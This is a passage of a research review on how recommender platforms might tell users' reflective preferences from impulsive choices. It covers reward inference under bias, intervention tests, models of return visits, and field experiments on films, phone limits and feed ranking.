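Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are very short, because each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. The reversed explanation is the tempted one with two minus signs added, one to the reward function and one to the planner. The signs cancel, so the behaviour is identical and the programs are almost equally long. Even if the other three explanations were ruled out, simplicity could not settle whether this user wants essays or clips.

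The result about reversal is proved for any reasonable programming language. Someone could make the right answer the shortest program only by building that answer into the language. The claim that "tempted" is much longer than "greedy" is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much a full account of human bias would have to specify. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person's own judgements may change.

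Guessing a person's reward function wrongly could serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its regret (the value lost compared with the best course of action) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observation can't rule out that this one is correct.

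Still, people judge each other's lapses all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One is that people don't generally aim for the opposite of what they want, which few would dispute. Another is that advance choices are free of bias, and a platform could easily be wrong about that.

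### Inference with an explicit model of the bias

Evans and colleagues had already tried the constructive approach. They specify how a biased person chooses, treat the person's utilities, beliefs, noise and strength of bias as unknown, and use Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explain the observed choices. They exclude the reversed user by considering only agents who pursue what they want, however imperfectly.

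Their bias is hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Suppose that a clip is worth 8 at once and an essay is worth 12 a day after reading, with k = 1 and α = 1. If the user chooses for today, tomorrow or the day after, the logit rule gives:

| Days between choosing and watching | Discounted clip | Discounted essay | Picks clip |
|---|---|---|---|
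| 0 | 8 | 6 | 88% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3 | 42% |

A platform that knew the form of the discounting, but not the two utilities or k, could solve for all three from the last column if it set α to 1 to fix the scale.

A platform that assumed the wrong form of bias would misjudge what the user values. The β formula for present bias shrinks every delayed reward by the same proportion, however long the delay. If the platform applied this formula to the choices at delays of zero and one day, it would conclude from the 50 per cent that the user values the clip and the essay equally, when the user values the essay one and a half times as much. Choices at a delay of two days would expose the error, because the formula wrongly predicts 50 per cent there too. Data can therefore rule out some models of bias if the platform collects choices at enough different delays.

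Evans and colleagues tested their method on cartoon maps in which a person walks to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut store and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the café. Alice is "naive" because she does not foresee the temptation, while Beth is "sophisticated" because she plans around it. Beth's detour is evidence that she would rather not end up with a doughnut, since someone happy to have one would have little reason to avoid the store. On a platform, the equivalent might be a user who types in the address of a friend's page to avoid opening the feed.

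In one test, the same person went to the doughnut store twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. This probability is higher if the model assigns a lower initial probability to very noisy behaviour.

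Of 50 people who saw the same three maps, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is consistent with the model's answer, but also with an even split. Another experiment supports the model more clearly. Its 120 participants, who had already seen the person walk to the café twice, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

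When participants lacked that background, they more often offered explanations based on ordinary tastes or false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing that a nearer doughnut store was open. Likewise, a user who scrolls past an essay may be giving in to something more tempting or not know that the essay is good. Evans and colleagues include false beliefs in the model for this reason. They also acknowledge that human judgement is an imperfect standard. The people on the maps are imaginary, so nobody can ask them what they really wanted.

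### What a platform learns by intervening

So far the platform has only observed the user. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer who sees only the user's choices can learn by interfering with what happens to the user. Their user chooses repeatedly among several options, each with a fixed success rate that the user has to discover. Before each choice, the user draws one plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw (Thompson sampling). The bias distorts what the user experiences, so a failure may feel like a success.

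In the simplest version the distortion never changes. Let s be the probability that a real success feels like one, and f the probability that a real failure feels like a success. Then

felt success rate = s × real rate + f × (1 − real rate)

The user learns from the felt rates, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell the users apart better than chance, however long the record.

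In one of their simulations, s = 0.3 and f = 0.8, so an option that succeeds 90 per cent of the time seems to succeed 35 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time seems to succeed 75 per cent of the time. The user will tend to settle on the worse option, and their record of choices will look like that of someone who has found the better one.

The other version is confirmation bias, in which a user who is confident in an option tends to experience its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck permanently on an inferior option. In a simulation with four options and 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones, relative to always choosing the best option. It remains an open question whether choices alone could reveal this bias.

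An observer can reveal the bias by making one option fail m times in a row and then checking whether the user still picks it. Suppose the user's initial beliefs about the option's success rate follow a Beta(5, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 83 per cent. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a success rate of 23 per cent, while a biased user who has experienced all 16 as successes expects 95 per cent.

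Biechy and colleagues also calculate how many failures are enough to keep the error rate at or below a chosen level δ. The required number is the smallest m for which

L₀ ≤ δ/6 and L₁ ≤ δ/6

L₀ is an upper limit on the chance that an unbiased user still draws a success rate above some low threshold x for the tested option. L₁ is an upper limit on the chance that a biased user draws 1 − y or less. The thresholds depend on the rival options: at least one rival must almost always come out above x, and the rivals must hardly ever exceed 1 − y. For a user who starts from Beta(5, 1), the paper's general expressions simplify to

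L₀ = (m + 5)(m + 4)(m + 3)(m + 2)/24 × (1 − x)^(m + 1)

L₁ = (1 − y)^(m + 5)

Both shrink towards zero as m grows, so some finite number of failures is always enough, provided the biased user is confident enough in the option from the start. With δ = 0.1 and the rivals used in the simulation, the formula gives 260 failures. That is very cautious, since 16 forced rounds were enough to classify simulated users with 95 per cent accuracy. When users were free to switch, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users faced only about 10 forced failures because they soon switched.

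The test can miss a distortion that never changes. If failures always feel like failures (f = 0), a forced failure affects the biased user and their unbiased double in the same way, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

The experiments used simulated users and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, but no people. As an observer, Qwen3-4B performed at chance level when given only the choices. When it was also told which failures the experimenters had forced, its yes-or-no answers were 68 per cent accurate.

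On a feed, the equivalent might be 16 bad videos in a row from a user's favourite channel. Biechy and colleagues consider even that far too disruptive for real use, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The bias they study also differs from impulse. Someone who watches a clip, enjoys it for a minute and regrets it afterwards has judged the outcome correctly and may still do the same tomorrow. The theorems do not cover gentler interventions aimed at impulse, such as turning off autoplay or suggesting breaks.

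### Return visits as evidence of utility

Platforms also record when people come back, which may help separate span from moreishness where session lengths cannot. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) propose inferring utility from return visits. They assume that a worthwhile session keeps drawing a person back for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon wears off.

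They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at any moment is

base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁r₁e^(−r₁t) + a₂r₂e^(−r₂t))

where t is the time since the visit in question. The number a₁ is how many extra visits the session triggers on average through System 1, and r₁ is how fast that effect fades. The numbers a₂ and r₂ do the same for System 2. Agarwal and colleagues assume that r₁ is larger than r₂, so the impulsive effect fades faster.

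Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw. Each item has a list of numbers describing its features, and each user has two lists, one for moreishness and one for utility. The better the average item in a session matches one of the user's lists, the higher the corresponding value, a₁ or a₂.

With the decay rates from the paper's simulations, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1, and with a₁ = a₂ = 0.25, a single visit adds this much to the rate:

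| Time since the visit | Fast component | Slow component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

Long after a visit, almost all of its remaining effect comes from the slow component. An analyst can therefore estimate that component from late returns, project it back to the time of the visit, and attribute the rest of the early surge to the fast component. Comparing sessions with different content then shows which features contribute to each component.

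Agarwal and colleagues prove that all the parameters are identifiable under their assumptions, and that maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed visits most probable, approach the true values as data accumulate. They assume that the two decay rates differ, that the platform already knows the items' features, and that the sessions vary enough to cover every feature. They also assume that during at least one stretch of time the user sees the same items whenever they arrive, as happens when a feed has not yet refreshed, and that what a session contains does not depend on when the user visited before.

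The simulations used 1,000 items with ten features each, and sessions of one to six randomly chosen items. The estimates improved with more data and with a wider gap between the decay rates, levelling off at rates of 4 and 1. When both rates were 1, the method still estimated the rates reasonably well but could hardly tell the user's moreishness list from the utility list.

The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would help only if those users also have the same utilities.

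They then compared two ways of choosing the ten best items. Ranking by estimated utility reached 0.5, the highest score possible in the simulation. Ranking by "engagement", which they defined as the sum of the moreishness and utility lists, lost almost half of that score when the two lists conflicted even slightly.

Much of that sudden drop comes from how they built the test. The items cluster around ten directions, one of which matches the user's utility list exactly. When the lists are unrelated, the cluster around that direction ties on engagement with a moreish one whose utility score is only 0.25. Even a slight conflict between the lists breaks the tie in favour of the moreish cluster. A real catalogue with many items in between would probably produce a gentler decline. In another simulation, ranking by engagement did better as the share of useful items grew, because there was less moreish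 content to choose.

Agarwal and colleagues generated all the data from the same model they then fitted, so these simulations show that the method works if people return for the reasons assumed in the model. The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the paper stipulates that the slow one is utility. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were swapped.

Useful content does not always bring people back, and content that brings them back is not always useful. A video that teaches someone to fix a dripping tap for good may be very useful but give them no reason to return. A gambling stream that leaves someone with a craving for weeks would produce a strong slow component, and the method would recommend more of it. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of how their last visits went. They cite evidence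 that utility and long-term retention go together, and expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right. That may be true on average, but the method could still fail the users who most need protection.

The condition on past visits is also hard to meet outside a simulation. A platform may show its most tempting clips to people who have been away for a week, or send them notifications. The length of the gap then affects what they see, which in turn affects when they come back. The simulations avoided this problem by selecting items at random, and a platform could imitate that by randomising part of some users' feeds. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that daily routines, seasons and changes to the ranking system could confound the estimates. They would handle some of this by letting the base rate vary over time.

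Even if the method works, a platform can't simply maximise visits, because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it could do so by making every session moreish enough to trigger a quick return. Return visits are informative about utility only after the visits driven by utility have been separated from those driven by moreishness, and a platform that rewards all visits equally ignores that difference.

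Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested their dual-system Hawkes model in a real-world setting. An earlier measurement model, applied to Twitter data, instead estimates how closely each engagement signal tracks utility. Accurate predictions of when people return would not be enough to validate the Hawkes model, because a model that treated craving as utility could predict returns equally well. A test would also have to check whether the content with the largest slow component is what the same users choose in advance or say they value.

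## Experiments that measure the gap between impulsive and considered choices

Psychologists and economists have long compared what people choose on the spot with what they choose in advance. Their studies measure two gaps, one in how much time people spend and one in what content they choose. Someone who watches an hour of prank videos every evening might, on reflection, want only twenty minutes of them, or a full hour of something else. A time limit would help in the first case and a different selection of videos in the second. Studies of phone use mostly measure time, while studies of films measure the choice of content, so a large gap in one does not imply a large gap in the other.

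### Films for tonight and films for later

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, had people make real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, picking either a whole series at once or one film at a time. People who pick a series at once will watch most of the films later, so present bias should affect their choices less. As the researchers predicted, people chose more highbrow films when they picked the whole series at once. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw.

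People also pick more variety when they choose several items together for later than when they choose each item just before consuming it, as Read and Loewenstein (1995) describe in *Diversification Bias*. Someone ordering three films at once may include a documentary simply to avoid three comedies, which would raise the number of highbrow films even if the person had no present bias. Read and colleagues expected and found both this effect and present bias. They end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, but they can't tell from their experiments.

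Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied the order in which people watched films they had already rented. They used four months of records from 2006 from Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post rental company. The 4,474 customers in the analysis could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked without late fees. Customers made choices for the future when they ranked films in a queue to be sent to them, and choices for the present when they picked a disc to watch that night. The order in which they returned the discs roughly records these present choices.

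Milkman and colleagues placed the films on a scale from "should" (mostly long-term benefit) to "want" (mostly short-term enjoyment). They used 145 American volunteers' ratings of 500 Quickflix films and estimated scores for the rest of the catalogue from features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a war documentary from 1942, scored closest to the "should" end.

The main test used 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned about 12 per cent of the pairs in reverse order. The rate was 13.3 per cent when the first film was more of a should than the second, and 11.3 per cent when it was more of a want. After adjusting for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points. Customers also kept should films longer. The same person was estimated to keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than the action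 film *Alien vs. Predator*. Holding time does not measure time spent watching, and some discs may have gone back unwatched.

The measured gap is small, but it is probably an underestimate, because the second disc sometimes arrived after the customer had watched the first, which left no chance to reverse the order. Customers were also choosing among at most three discs they had picked themselves, whereas a feed puts every documentary next to an endless supply of clips. The gap also varied a lot between customers. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, only 55 per cent held "should" films longer, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

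Present bias is one possible explanation, but customers might also sensibly keep a demanding film at hand until they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues argue that experience would then make no difference, yet customers who had rented more discs showed less of a delay. They estimate that the effect of a film's should score on holding time was 38 per cent smaller for a customer whose number of rentals was one standard deviation above average. When they asked 121 people who had rented DVDs why they had returned such films out of order, about 65 per cent said the want film was more appealing when the moment came, while 31 per cent said they were saving the should film for the right mood.

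These answers support present bias but do not rule out the alternative, which almost a third of people chose. The decline with experience could also mean that customers became better at predicting their moods. Customers may also have made their mistake when adding films to the queue, rather than when deciding what to watch. A customer who ordered a documentary for variety, or to feel cultured, and then never felt like watching it would produce the same record as one who really wanted to see it but kept giving in to action films.

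Milkman and colleagues cite another laboratory study, by Khan (2007), that found a similar pattern for films. Their own results also hold when they replace the volunteers' ratings with those of five research assistants. These findings replicate the general prediction in other settings and with other methods, but they do not repeat the 1999 experiment, so they do not show how large its effect would be in a new sample.

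### A bonus, a limit and 31 per cent of use

The best evidence on time use comes from a field experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), reported in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and analysed data from 1,933 of them. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen but did not record what the app showed. The experiment therefore measures time per app, but cannot identify which posts or videos people would rather have skipped.

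Allcott and colleagues focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. They assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of the participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps during one three-week period, up to $150. About 60 per cent could set daily limits for each app on their phone, and changes to these limits took effect only the next day.

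Participants learned three weeks in advance whether they would get the bonus. Compared with people who were not offered it, they changed their use as follows:

| Three-week period | Change in minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Before the bonus began | −5 |
| While it was paid | −56 |
| First period after it ended | −19 |
| Second period after it ended | −12 |

The reduction while people received the bonus shows how strongly they respond to a price. The later reductions are evidence of habit, since people still used the apps less after the payments stopped. Neither result shows a self-control problem, because people can form habits they fully endorse, such as calling a friend every Sunday.

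The limits are meant to isolate self-control. They cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, even though participants were not paid to set them. Allcott and colleagues treat temptation as an extra pull that affects people when they use an app but not when they plan their use. They assume the limits remove this pull completely, so the fall in use equals the use that temptation directly causes.

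To get from there to the long-run share, they have to add habit. In their model, past use builds up a "habit stock", which raises present use:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

The factor ρ is the share of the stock that survives from one three-week period to the next. The fading of the bonus effect provides an estimate of it. In the last period, use is lower partly because people used the apps less while the bonus was paid, and partly because they went on using them less in the period after that. Separating the two gives

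ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29

or 0.299 with unrounded figures. Each extra minute of habit stock adds an estimated 1.15 minutes of use. For someone whose daily use is steady, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times that use. Habit therefore adds 1.15 × 0.43, or about 0.49 minutes, for every minute of regular use.

In the first three weeks the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If temptation disappeared for good, those minutes would go first, followed by the 12 that habit had built on them, then the 6 built on those, and so on:

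long-run reduction = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Self-control problems account for an estimated 31 per cent of use (48 divided by 153). The three economists round this to about one-third in *Digital addiction*, a Brookings policy brief of June 2026. The brief draws on the same 2020 experiment, so it is not a second measurement.

The 16 per cent reduction was measured in a randomised comparison, whereas the 31 per cent reduction was predicted by a model and not observed. Under the model, the effect of the limits should grow as the habit fades, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Until someone observes the limits over a longer period, the 31 per cent figure depends on a fading of habit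 that the limit group's behaviour did not confirm.

Other assumptions make the estimate conservative. Participants could "snooze" a limit, in most cases after a delay, so the limits probably left some temptation in place. Most of the paper's alternative calculations produce larger effects, as does reweighting the sample to resemble American adults. But the participants had all volunteered, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the researchers guided people through setting their limits. People also spent about half of the time they saved on the six apps using other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set a limit.

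The effect of temptation again varies widely between participants. By the model's estimates, it adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Cutting everyone's feed by a third would be far too much for some users and too little for others.

The problem looks smaller in money than in minutes. The response to the bonus implies that a charge of $1.09 an hour would bring use down to the level people would choose in advance. The user's loss rises from almost nothing on the first minute beyond that level to the full rate on the last, so it averages half of $1.09 an hour. Over 24.3 minutes a day, that comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 in three weeks. Allcott and colleagues warn that they can't tell how the loss accumulates over longer periods, when people might gain peace of mind or miss their friends.

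The experiment also tests the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users foresee their own lapses. People without the bonus or the limits used the apps an average of 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of only about 4 per cent. Even this small error implies that participants underestimated temptation by about a quarter. Participants accurately predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, yet they hardly cut back before it began, although doing so would have made the later reduction easier. This suggests that people may know how a habit works and still ignore it when they use their phones.

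### Why someone would want a limit

A person whose preferences never conflicted would have no use for a time limit. She would stop after thirty minutes if she wanted to, and a limit would only keep her from continuing if something important came up. Someone who sets a limit therefore shows that she expects to make a choice later that she rejects now.

Of the people who could set limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 89 per cent at some point chose ones strict enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in place in the last three weeks. Participants also considered whether they would prefer the bonus or a fixed payment equal to what they expected to earn from it. Someone with no inner conflict should take the fixed payment, which brings the same money without having to cut back. But 24 per cent said they had valued the bonus more highly because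 they wanted an incentive to use their phone less.

People may also set limits for reasons unrelated to temptation. The surveys asked participants how much time they would like to spend on each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match, so some may have done it to please the researchers. Carrera and colleagues (2021), whose work Allcott and colleagues discuss, showed that such pressure can create an apparent demand for commitment, as can simple error. Phone Dashboard also sent warnings five minutes and one minute before a limit took effect, which would be useful to people who lose track of time rather than give in to temptation.

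Error could be especially misleading when participants put a price on the limits. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. They chose from a list of payments that ran from $20 down to −$1, so someone who didn't care about the limits and answered carelessly could overstate their value by up to $20 but understate it by only $1. Part of the $4.20 may therefore be noise that does not average out.

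Noise is unlikely to explain everything. People who set stricter limits also tended to put a higher price on them, report more signs of addiction and want a larger reduction in their screen time. Careless answers would not produce these correlations. A wish to please the researchers could produce some of them, but it would have to last for weeks after the final survey. A smaller experiment by Hoong (2021), cited by Allcott and colleagues, compared people's actual use with their predicted and ideal use and also pointed to substantial self-control problems.

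Few people use limits outside the experiment, which remains puzzling. Only 5 per cent of those who completed the first survey already had an app for this purpose. Existing tools may be too easy to get around, people may not know about them, or the time they lose may not be worth the trouble of setting limits. The estimate of $4.62 over three weeks makes the last explanation fairly plausible.

The limits people set would have cut their earlier screen time by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them, far more than the actual reduction. A person who snoozes a limit may be giving in to temptation or may have a good reason, such as a friend in trouble who needs to talk. A platform that treated every limit as the user's considered preference and every snooze as a lapse would misjudge people who had a good reason to snooze.

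### Algorithms trained on quick choices

If people choose differently when they decide quickly, an algorithm trained on their quick decisions should reproduce the difference. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this for prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions than in slow ones. Suppose a user would open 10 per cent of her friends' posts, whatever their group, if she took time to think, but opens only 8 per cent of the posts from friends of another group when she scrolls quickly. An algorithm trained on her quick scrolling will score those posts a fifth lower and show her fewer of them, which gives her fewer chances to correct the scores.

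In the study's laboratory part, more automatic behaviour seemed to produce more biased algorithms. In the Facebook part, which is the audit Kleinberg et al. cite, Agan and colleagues found bias in the main feed but detected none in the friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately.

A bias too small to detect may still exist, so the contrast is convincing only if the two estimates also differ clearly from each other. Agan (2025) registered the online laboratory experiments under the paper's title in July 2025, more than two years after the 2023 version of the paper. The registration therefore can't show that the researchers had fixed their analysis before obtaining the earlier results.

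The study is about content, specifically whose posts people see, rather than how long they stay. It addresses the central concern about feeds more directly than the film or phone experiments, because it traces the gap from people's behaviour into a ranking. However, it covers only prejudice, and an algorithm might pick up a taste for clips over documentaries to a different degree. The Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary that Agan and colleagues use "preferences" as shorthand for more considered choices, because nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants.

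### Regret and its own biases

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, most people said they had used their smartphone too much over the past three weeks, and on average this group would have liked to cut their use by 34 per cent. Another 42 per cent said they had used it the right amount, and only 0.5 per cent said too little.

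Participants' answers depended strongly on the activity. The average participant wanted to spend 22 per cent less time on Facebook, the largest reduction for any app, but was content with the time spent on email, news and maps, and wanted slightly more time for phone calls, music and podcasts. Regret therefore reflects more than a general unease about screens, and a platform that treated all phone use as equally suspect would often be wrong.

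*Reflect, not Regret* (Cho et al., 2021) followed 29 Android users for a week, logging which features they used in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk and asking which uses they regretted. Regret varied between features of the same app. Recommended posts next to a search box tended to sidetrack people who had opened the app for something else, while short recommended videos tempted users to watch just a bit more. With 29 people, the study is better suited to finding such patterns than to measuring how common they are. It also mixes the two gaps, because someone may regret watching a video because of its content or because they then watched ten more.

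More recent work on short videos has focused on interrupting people. In Meinhardt and colleagues' experiment, the pop-up suggesting a break had its greatest advantage among impulsive participants. Similarly, in Allcott and colleagues' survey measures, the bonus and the limits had two to three times as much benefit for people who strongly wanted to cut back at the start as for the others. Both results fit the view that self-control is a serious problem for some users and a minor one for many.

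People report regret after the fact, and the timing can distort it. Suppose an evening of videos brings a viewer 7 units of enjoyment and causes 5 units of tiredness the next day. A day ahead, she would judge the evening worthwhile, because both effects are still in the future and the enjoyment is larger. The next morning, the enjoyment is over and only the tiredness is left, so she may well regret the evening. If the tiredness had been 10 units, she would also regret it, but with good reason. Researchers could tell the two cases apart from a choice she made the day before, but not from her regret alone.

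People may also say they regret scrolling because it sounds respectable, and the question may shape the answer. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, notes that psychologists have found that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them. He imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in it. Similarly, a participant may have had no ideal amount of Facebook use in mind until a researcher asked for one. The answer can still be true, since thinking about a question is one way of working out what one wants, but it depends on how and when the researcher asks.

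Participants set their own limits in advance, so hindsight can't explain why they restricted the next day's use, or why most of them kept doing so for weeks. The other two problems remain, since people may also set a limit to look responsible or because the survey gave them the idea.

Another check is whether people get closer to their ideal use when they cut back. If people always wanted a third less than whatever they had, the gap between actual and ideal use would stay the same as their use fell. In the experiment, the gap narrowed by about 9 percentage points with the bonus and 5 with the limits. Participants also reported less mindless use and less sleep lost to their phones, and the bonus group reported better concentration. People seem to have been right that they would prefer to use these apps less, but after a few weeks of lower use, neither group showed a detectable change in happiness,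 life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

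## Experiments that rank content by what users say they want

Time limits and break reminders change how long people scroll, but not how posts are selected. Several research teams have instead changed the selection, comparing feeds ranked by engagement with feeds ranked by what users say they want, by time of posting, or by a social goal such as less hostility. Only ranking by what users say they want tries to measure anything like a reflective preference, usually with one quick question per item.

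### Recommending the article people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first trained their models on data from 898 people. Each person looked at 52 social media posts about news articles and answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also rated how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later.

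The 6,488 people in the main experiment answered only the questions about reading now and saving for later, for 42 of the articles. From these answers, the models predicted which of the other ten articles each person would actually most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read. Each person then received a recommendation for the "actual" pick, the "ideal" pick or a random article. None of them had stated an ideal preference, so the models relied on the training group's answers to predict it. A platform would face a similar task, since it could survey a few thousand users but would have to predict everyone else's ideal preferences.

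The guesses were moderately good. The predicted favourite was among the person's true top three out of ten at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent by chance.

Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The main comparison used the 2,504 participants for whom the two models picked different articles. For instance, the ideal model was more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to suggest one about a paternity scandal.

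| Outcome | Actual pick | Ideal pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant. People enjoyed the ideal picks less but thought they had gained more from them, as one would expect if engagement and reflective preference differ. The difference in willingness to use the service again is small, and people stated this intention minutes after reading. Khambatta and colleagues did not observe whether anyone came back.

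The choice in the first row also differed from a click on a feed. The researchers told participants that anyone who declined the recommendation would get an article drawn at random from a set of ten, and 60 per cent of those offered their ideal pick said they preferred the random one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This kept the two groups comparable, but on a real feed, users don't benefit from articles they don't open.

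A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much this matters. If the lowest score for feeling better off, 1, counts as no benefit and only people who choose the article read it, the ideal pick delivers 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points on average and the actual pick 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. The ideal pick's benefit per reader is a third higher, but fewer people read it, so its advantage almost disappears. These figures are crude, because people who choose an article probably get more out of it than people who have to read it, but they illustrate Anwar and colleagues' argument that a recommendation is worth little if the user is unlikely to take it up.

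Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. Even so, the two models would have recommended the same article to about half of the training group. With an ordinary selection of news, the overlap would probably be larger and the benefit of switching smaller.

It is also unclear what the "ideally" question measured. In the training study, personalised picks scored 6.6 points higher on actual preference than the article with the highest average rating. For ideal preference, personalisation added only 3.2 points. The gain may be smaller because useful articles are useful to nearly everyone. But the word "ideally" may also prompt people to name what a well-informed adult ought to read, and a question about feeling "better off" could prompt the same answer. Both questions would then partly measure how respectable an article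 seems. The lower enjoyment scores are some evidence against this, because they show that participants did not simply rate the worthier article higher on every question.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

A feed presents many posts at once, including political ones, where impulse and reflection might differ most. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets together in random order, saying for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter (yes, indifferent or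 no).

The table compares the engagement timeline with the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
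| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the amount of anger in timelines follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means that the average engagement timeline is angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological ones. The comparison holds constant whom people follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the extra anger.

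The last two rows bear most directly on reflective preferences. Internal tests at Twitter had shown that the engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer. Yet in the audit, users liked the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen in order of posting. Across all topics, they liked its selections slightly more. The audit therefore found a mismatch in politics but gives no reason to think that engagement ranking fails users in general.

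Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third timeline, which contained the ten tweets each person had rated highest. The two original timelines had an average of 2.35 tweets in common, according to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), so there were only about 18 different tweets to choose from. If a user said yes to six of the 18, no to five, and was indifferent to seven, the new timeline would contain the six they wanted and four of the seven picked at random.

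The timeline ranked by what users said they wanted was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline, and people felt happier reading its tweets. It also contained more tweets people wanted, but this isn't a finding because the timeline was built to do that. Nobody scrolled through the new timeline as a feed, and the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

The new timeline also showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side.

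Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where engagement ranking favoured posts from users' own racial or religious groups more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. If so, a feed that corrects for impulse will not broaden users' political reading and might narrow it.

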